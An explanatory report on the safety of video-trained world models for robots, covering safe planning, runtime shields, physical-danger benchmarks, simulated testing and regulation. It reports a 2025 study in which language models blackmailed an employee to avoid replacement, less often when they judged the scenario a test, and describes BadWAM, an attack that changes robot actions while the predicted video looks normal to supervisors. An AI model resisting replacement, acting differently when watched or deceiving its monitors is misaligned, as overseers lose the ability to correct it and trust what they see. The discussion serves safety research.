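*SafeDreamer* (2023) offers some of the best experimental support for planning with predicted safety costs. It adds such costs to an agent of the Dreamer type and was tested on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which agents incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. The general method, which mathematicians call Lagrangian, chooses behaviour that maximises:

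expected reward − λ × (expected cost − allowed cost)

The weight λ rises while the agent exceeds its allowance for unsafe behaviour, which makes that behaviour less and less rewarding. The trained agents committed almost no safety violations using only camera images.

However, SafeDreamer's agents learned each task separately and committed many safety violations as they learned. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot many of them would be collisions. The paper suggests pretraining the world model on recordings from several tasks, and it leaves real robots to future work. Training on dense video might help a robot make fewer dangerous mistakes while learning, but SafeDreamer didn't test this.

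A limit on average cost can also permit rare disasters. A robot that causes $1 of damage on every hundredth trip and one that causes $10,000 of damage on every millionth trip both average one cent a trip, so both would meet a limit of two cents. Engineers who care about severe accidents have to set a separate limit on the probability of those accidents.

Another safeguard makes the planner avoid predictions that the model is unsure about:

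adjusted score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. Subtracting this uncertainty, multiplied by a weight λ, from the predicted reward reduces model exploitation. Suppose a shortcut over an unfamiliar floor has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while a familiar corridor has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. If λ is 1, the adjusted scores are 6 and 7.5, so the robot takes the corridor.

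Wang and colleagues cite several methods of this kind, including MOPO (2020), and evidence that better uncertainty estimates can improve planning. But the tests mostly measured task success rather than physical safety, and in some settings unreliable estimates made performance worse. A large penalty can also prevent a robot from taking harmless actions.

The penalty would not help the robot that lost track of the obstacle if all its models started from the same faulty description of the scene. They would all predict a clear path, and the estimated uncertainty would be low. Models trained on the same footage can also share the same gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence that a rare hazard is absent.

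A runtime shield addresses this problem by checking each command outside the planner. It can block a dangerous command, change it slightly or hand control to a simpler backup system. For the robot above, the shield could keep the speed low enough to stop within the distance that a separate sensor shows to be clear. With a delay of 0.6 seconds and 1.2 metres of clear floor, the speed limit would be about 1.3 metres a second. The robot would need to slow only slightly, and the limit would work even though the world model no longer represented the obstacle.

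This calculation assumes that the obstacle stays still, the sensor works and the brakes perform as expected. Published guarantees for shields depend on similar assumptions. Wang and colleagues warn that a shield using the same camera or internal state as the planner may fail when the planner does. They also point out that a system can detect a problem and still fail to recover from it. The quadcopter experiment showed that prediction errors could reveal an unexpected force, but it did not show that the aircraft could always respond in time.

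Shields, which filter out unsafe actions, are easiest to build when a system describes the world in a few known quantities, such as position and speed. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds that work on such filtering for robots has mostly used simpler models of this kind, and that extending it to video models remains a challenge. For now, the most dependable protection for a video-trained robot probably comes from conventional sensors, speed limits and force limits that don't rely on its video model.

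### What a check can miss

A check on a predicted outcome can't detect a hazard that the model has left out. If the model produces the same internal vector for a closed glass door and an open doorway, every guardrail that reads only that vector must give both scenes the same score. It will either let a robot walk into the glass door or stop it from using the open doorway.

Compression makes this possible, and it also makes latent prediction efficient. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, says that its models ignore unpredictable details. The texture of grass is unpredictable, but so is the exact moment a child runs into the road. A model trained to complete a task may also discard whatever doesn't affect the task, including information that affects safety. Researchers have tried to prevent this with PIGDreamer, which gives a model extra information about hazards during training, but Wang and colleagues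 note that it has been shown to work only in simulated control.

Even if the vector encodes a hazard, people may not be able to read it. V-JEPA 2 spreads an object's direction of motion across dozens of features, so a guardrail about a moving knife can't simply look up the knife's direction. Developers would have to train another network to interpret the vector, but that network could also be wrong, and the planner might then favour plans whose danger it underestimates. Wang and colleagues reply that developers can still test what such a model predicts and how it ranks plans. In their view, developers still lack a proven link between the model's internal numbers and a particular physical hazard.

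Generated video is easier for people to inspect, but a robot's movements may not match it. Wang and colleagues describe BadWAM, a simulated attack on world action models that changed the robot's actions while leaving the predicted video nearly the same, so a supervisor watching only the video would have seen little sign of trouble. In another experiment, corrupting a controller's predictions barely affected its performance, which suggests that its actions depended little on them. Developers therefore need to test whether a robot does what the predicted video shows before relying on that video as a safety check. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, describes the safety questions raised by world action models as unexplored.

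Accurate predictions also don't determine which outcomes are acceptable. A guardrail against collisions won't stop a robot from gripping someone's arm too hard or spilling hot soup. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers can often write precise rules for limited purposes such as avoiding collisions, but that "harm" is vague and people disagree about borderline cases. Making guardrails unchangeable is an advantage only if they cover the right things, and it would make any mistakes in them hard to correct.

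Separating the goals from the world model lets engineers inspect and test the goals directly, which is difficult when training has mixed the two into a single network. But it also makes the goals easier to replace. Somebody with a copy of the software could remove the guardrails, keep the world model and give the planner a harmful task. A more accurate world model would make the resulting plans more effective.

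## Safety evaluations and the rules that apply

In November 2026, researchers showed twelve AI models pictures of household scenes and asked whether carrying out an instruction there would be dangerous. Ten judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. Developers' published tests of physical safety mostly measure whether a model can recognise danger. No developer appears to have published a test of whether a video-trained model gives its users dangerous new physical abilities.

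### What developers disclose

Developers of video models have mostly reported on harmful content and privacy. Nvidia's paper on the first Cosmos models describes filters that block harmful prompts, reject unsafe frames and blur faces. Google removes unsafe content and personal information from Veo's training data, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, it acknowledged new safety challenges and limited access to a small group, but gave no test results. In its V-JEPA 2 paper, Meta reports tests of recognition, prediction and robot control, but not safety. The model outputs vectors rather than pictures, so a content test would have little to check. Runway says that its trials of Praxis-1 with partner companies should ensure safety as well as performance, but its announcement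 includes no safety results.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is the model card for a vision-language model that plans a robot's work and leaves the movements to a separate controller. The card reports that ER 2 complies with Google's harmful-content policies about as well as the general model it is built on, with large gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people nearby. Its use is prohibited where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone, including in healthcare and transport.

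*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the stopping feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model's timing error is one reason to keep a separate sensor. When tested on finding the moment something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 1.3 metres in that time.

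None of these disclosures measures dangerous physical capability. A test of this might give people a demanding task, such as flying a drone through a building without satellite signals, and measure marginal risk as the difference between their results using the model and using existing tools.

The 2025 versions of the general safety frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. They have no category for robots or world models, so they would cover a world model only if it contributed to one of the listed dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have concentrated on language models and software agents, and neither appears to have published an evaluation of a robot or a world model. The lack of evaluations is easier to defend while video models still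 get simple physics wrong, but without a test nobody will know when that reason no longer holds.

### Recognising physical danger

The best-known tests of physical safety judgement are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the second version from American hospital reports and the physical limits of robots. It has three parts:

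- **Injury:** 319 written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in their mouth. The model names the likeliest injury, judges its severity and predicts whether a proposed action would help.
- **Video:** 287 clips of situations that turn dangerous. The model also gives the last moment at which somebody could have prevented the injury.
- **Constraints:** 164 pictures, each with a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model points to the objects that the robot can safely handle.

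In September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. The top models were only 74% accurate at judging the effect of an action. On video, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude, but much less for Gemini. Gemini's estimate of the last moment to intervene was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. The models broke a robot's physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of the image tasks.

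Jindal and colleagues suggest that the models' timing scores differ so much because the models saw different amounts of video in training. If so, dense video could make robots safer by helping them detect danger in time. The researchers didn't vary the training data, so they can't confirm this explanation.

Veo 3, a video generation model, made the clips for the video part of the test, and the researchers discarded those that looked unreal or broke the laws of physics. That part therefore contains only accidents that Veo 3 could depict convincingly, which may exclude the more complicated ones.

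Newer models do better on safety evaluations. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robotics models improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks, by 6% on text and 10% on video. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Google DeepMind both wrote the ASIMOV benchmarks and trained these models, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

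Recognising a hazard in a clip is easier than managing a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that supervises a robot controller. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervisor has to refuse tasks that break operating limits and stop the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close. It also has to withhold tasks that the controller probably can't do, and ask a person for help when an instruction is unclear.

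### Acting on what a model knows

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how far safety judgement carries over into action. It used 91 hazardous scenes in a simulator, each with three reworded instructions. In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse. The simulator records harm when the scene reaches a dangerous state, such as a box of tissues resting on a lit burner.

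The results for half of the models show the range:

| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% | 22.0% |
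| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 93.8% |

Qwen caused little harm because it could rarely do the tasks. Across the twelve models, harm was about twice as common when only the picture showed the danger (49.7%) as when the original instruction stated it (25.2%). In about half of the harmful attempts, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6%, so some failures came from not applying knowledge the models already had.

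A better world model would help with only some of these failures. GPT-6 Astra hit the cat despite planning to avoid it, and an accurate prediction of the door's path might have prevented that. Better prediction would help less when a model puts medicine within a baby's reach, because the model may predict the movement perfectly without accounting for its consequences.

Chang and colleagues also tested eight vision-language controllers, which almost never refused. One of them, π0.5, caused harm in 19.0% of attempts, which rose to 34.6% after further training on harmless demonstrations of similar tasks because it could carry out more instructions. World action models also learn by imitating demonstrations, so they may have the same problem, but the study didn't test one.

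Few comparable tests have used real machines. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act in the physical world, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the harmful outcome in all five tasks of *RoboHarm*, a smaller benchmark in which the model controlled a physical arm. Each task had one trial. The review also describes an evaluation in which researchers stopped testing a leading model on real robots after its unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

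### A video model as a test track

Damage of this kind is a reason to test robots inside a video model first. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, proposed using one because handcrafted simulators often predict real results poorly. Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea with Veo 2, which they trained further on robot recordings. Their test works as follows:

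1. Veo receives the first images from the robot's four cameras.
2. The robot's controller sees the same images and the instruction, and outputs its next movements.
3. Veo generates what all four cameras would show if the robot made those movements.
4. The controller receives the generated images and chooses again, for eight seconds in all. A person then judges whether the robot succeeded.

The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller on five tasks, both in simulation with the video model Veo and in over 1,600 trials on real robots. Veo ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Veo correctly predicted that a new object to handle would hurt performance more than a new background.

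The same method can stage dangerous scenes without endangering anyone. The simulated robot touched a person's hand next to a red block when told to grab the block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the lid. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

Runway's widely quoted correlation of 0.95 comes from a similar test. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight controllers through 1,450 simulated attempts at tabletop tasks. About ten people rated the progress in each attempt, and the researchers compared each controller's average progress in simulation with its average on a real robot arm. With only eight controllers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. The simulation ranked the best and worst controllers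 correctly, with small errors in the order of the other six.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989, also for eight controllers, using an AI model as the judge. These results make video models a credible way to choose which controllers to test on hardware.

### Why a good ranking can miss a rare hazard

A correlation measures whether controllers that do better in the simulation also do better in reality. The correlation would still be 1 if the simulation halved every success rate, so Chen and colleagues claim to predict how controllers rank, not their absolute success rates.

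Ranking controllers by success can also give a different order from ranking them by safety. Suppose one controller completes 90% of tasks and injures someone once in 10,000 attempts, while another completes 85% and injures someone once in 100,000. A simulation that correctly ranks them by success will place the more dangerous one first. In 1,450 attempts, the simulation would most likely show no injuries from either.

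Running more simulated attempts helps only if the video model depicts the accidents that would happen in reality. On a real robot, about 3,000 attempts without an accident would support an accident rate below one in 1,000. If the model depicts only one in five real accidents, 3,000 simulated attempts without an accident support only a real rate below one in 200.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of hazards a video model misses. Choromanski and colleagues give only examples of hazards that Veo found. They report that Veo has difficulty with contact, particularly with small objects, and that in one clip an object appeared from nowhere. Many injuries involve contact, so the model may be least accurate where accuracy matters most for a safety test. An eight-second clip is also too short to show a hazard that builds up slowly, such as a pan left on a hot stove.

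A hazard found in a video model is useful evidence because engineers can check it with props, but failure to find one is much weaker evidence of safety.

Training a robot in the same model makes the test even weaker, as in the Stanford brief's example of the car that learns to drive too fast in the rain. Training also favours behaviour that benefits from the model's errors, which is called model exploitation. Passing the test then shows only that the controller suits the model. Google's controllers avoided this problem because they learned from recordings of real robots. But the ordinary test scenes resembled the training data of both Veo and the controllers, so Veo and the controllers could still have the same gaps.

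Zhang and colleagues at Stanford point out that a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the seller's simulator, since only the seller knows the vehicle's sensors and past failures well enough to build one. They recommend that agencies be able to inspect the simulator, and that independent evaluators choose the test conditions and run the tests. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for approving a world model for safety-critical use.

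### Whether a model can recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Richer knowledge of the physical world could help a model recognise tests, for instance by noticing that a shadow in a simulator falls the wrong way.

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes mostly from text agents. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 language models in fictional companies, where they could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was a test. The experimenters didn't control what the model believed, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. None of the scenarios involved a robot or video.

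Chang and colleagues' study adds some evidence from simulated robots. In early trials, the models often called the baby in the scene a doll before acting on it, so the researchers added to the instructions that everything in the images was real. The models may have recognised that the scene was simulated, or they may have accurately described a crude picture of a baby. Either way, the likely effect was the opposite of the one in Anthropic's study, because a model that takes the baby for a doll will behave worse in the test than it might in a real home.

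Recognising generated video doesn't require much understanding of physics. In the original Physics-IQ study, Gemini 1.5 Pro could usually pick out the generated clip, except when Sora had made it. Extensive video training didn't make V-JEPA 2 good at noticing impossible events. Better video models would also make simulated tests look more real and so harder to recognise.

Training on dense video could plausibly help models recognise when they are being tested, but no experiment has shown this. Researchers could compare two versions of a controller, one with extra video training, in matched real and simulated scenes. They would need to measure both whether each version can tell real scenes from simulated ones and whether it behaves differently in them. The concern that a system might hide its behaviour during tests applies mainly to planners and agents that use a video model, because a model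 that only predicts vectors has no goal that hiding its behaviour would serve.

### Rules that depend on the model

Lawmakers can regulate a model because of how it was made and what it can do, or regulate the machine that uses it. The first approach works poorly for world models:

| Rule | What it applies to | A model that outputs only vectors or movements |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | As a guide, models trained with over 10^23 FLOP that generate language, or images or video from text | Probably missed |
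| Extra EU rules for systemic risk | General-purpose models, presumed to qualify above 10^25 FLOP | Missed if it doesn't count as general-purpose |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of foundation models trained with over 10^26 FLOP | Probably missed at present, mainly because it is too small |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any AI system, voluntarily | Covered, but without any obligation |
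| EU machinery law | Machines sold or used in the EU | Covered once it controls a machine |
| Vehicle safety law | Vehicles | Covered once it drives a vehicle |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Weapons with autonomous functions | Covered once it is part of a weapon |

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model is that it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. V-JEPA 2 meets neither condition, since it took less compute than that and generates neither language nor pictures. A version trained with a hundred times as much compute would meet only the first. Cosmos 3, which generates video from text, meets both, but it probably falls below the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

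The same training can therefore lead to different legal treatment. Tran notes that Nvidia's Cosmos base model generates video, while Cosmos Policy, a further-trained version, outputs motor commands. A developer who released only a model that outputs motor commands could argue that the guidelines do not cover it, although it might contain much of the same physical knowledge.

The criterion is only a guide, however. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by whether it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a controller that can operate many robots in many homes might qualify. The Commission's guidelines exclude models trained with enough compute but for a narrow use, such as weather forecasting. A court or regulator would have to decide whether a general robot controller is closer to a general-purpose model or a narrow one.

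The American state laws don't list kinds of output, though California's requires a foundation model to have "generality of output". The main reason they may not cover a video model is that it was trained with too little compute. Cosmos 3 Super probably used less than a tenth of the threshold. A robot planner built on a very large language model could exceed it, because California counts the compute used for the original model as well as for later training. Even then, the law focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a household robot that burns a child would normally fall under product liability law.

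NIST, the American standards agency, has a broader framework. It covers systems whose predictions or decisions affect physical environments, including models like V-JEPA 2, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI concentrates on systems that produce content, so it would fit a video generator better than a robot controller. Zhang and colleagues want NIST to develop shared methods for testing world models, and the agencies responsible for each industry to specify the conditions.

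They also argue that developers can easily get around thresholds based on model type, because the types are merging. They would instead base safeguards on how a system is used, with stricter requirements the closer it comes to acting in the real world.

### Rules that depend on the machine

Machinery law already works in roughly that way. From January 2027, a new EU regulation will require manufacturers to assess the risks of a machine's autonomous behaviour before selling it, even if the machine's model outputs vectors. It will also require outside assessment of certain safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning, but that may not cover a robot whose learned planner chooses its movements while conventional sensors and brakes provide the safety functions. This division could be sensible if the sensors and brakes catch the planner's mistakes, but they won't stop a robot from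 putting medicine beside a baby, since nothing moves too fast or hits anyone.

Vehicle rules deal more directly with simulation. In the EU, a manufacturer that uses simulated tests to get a fully automated vehicle approved has to show that the simulation is credible, including by comparing it with physical tests. The same requirement would apply to a learned simulator, and rare accidents would be the hardest to validate. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards, which barely cover how driving software predicts what will happen on the road. Regulators can order recalls and require reports of certain crashes, but they often learn of a flaw only after it has caused a crash.

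The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems with an exclusively military purpose. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and requires senior officials to approve some systems before development and again before use. It does not cover unarmed drones or simulators for rehearsing missions. Finding faults in such a simulator would therefore depend on ordinary military testing, even though soldiers might rely on its predictions in combat.

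Model weights that anyone can download are harder to classify under existing rules. The rules for general-purpose models may not apply to a controller that outputs only movements, and machinery law applies only when somebody builds the controller into a machine. A hobbyist or small company that does so becomes responsible for the robot's safety but usually doesn't have the developer's training data or records of past failures.

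After an accident, investigators will need to know whether the developer, the robot's manufacturer or its operator was at fault. Zhang and colleagues propose a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. If the model represents the scene only as vectors, investigators may be unable to interpret the record of the inferred state. The manufacturer would then also have to keep the camera images and a working copy of the model, so that investigators could replay the moments before the accident and test what the model had predicted.
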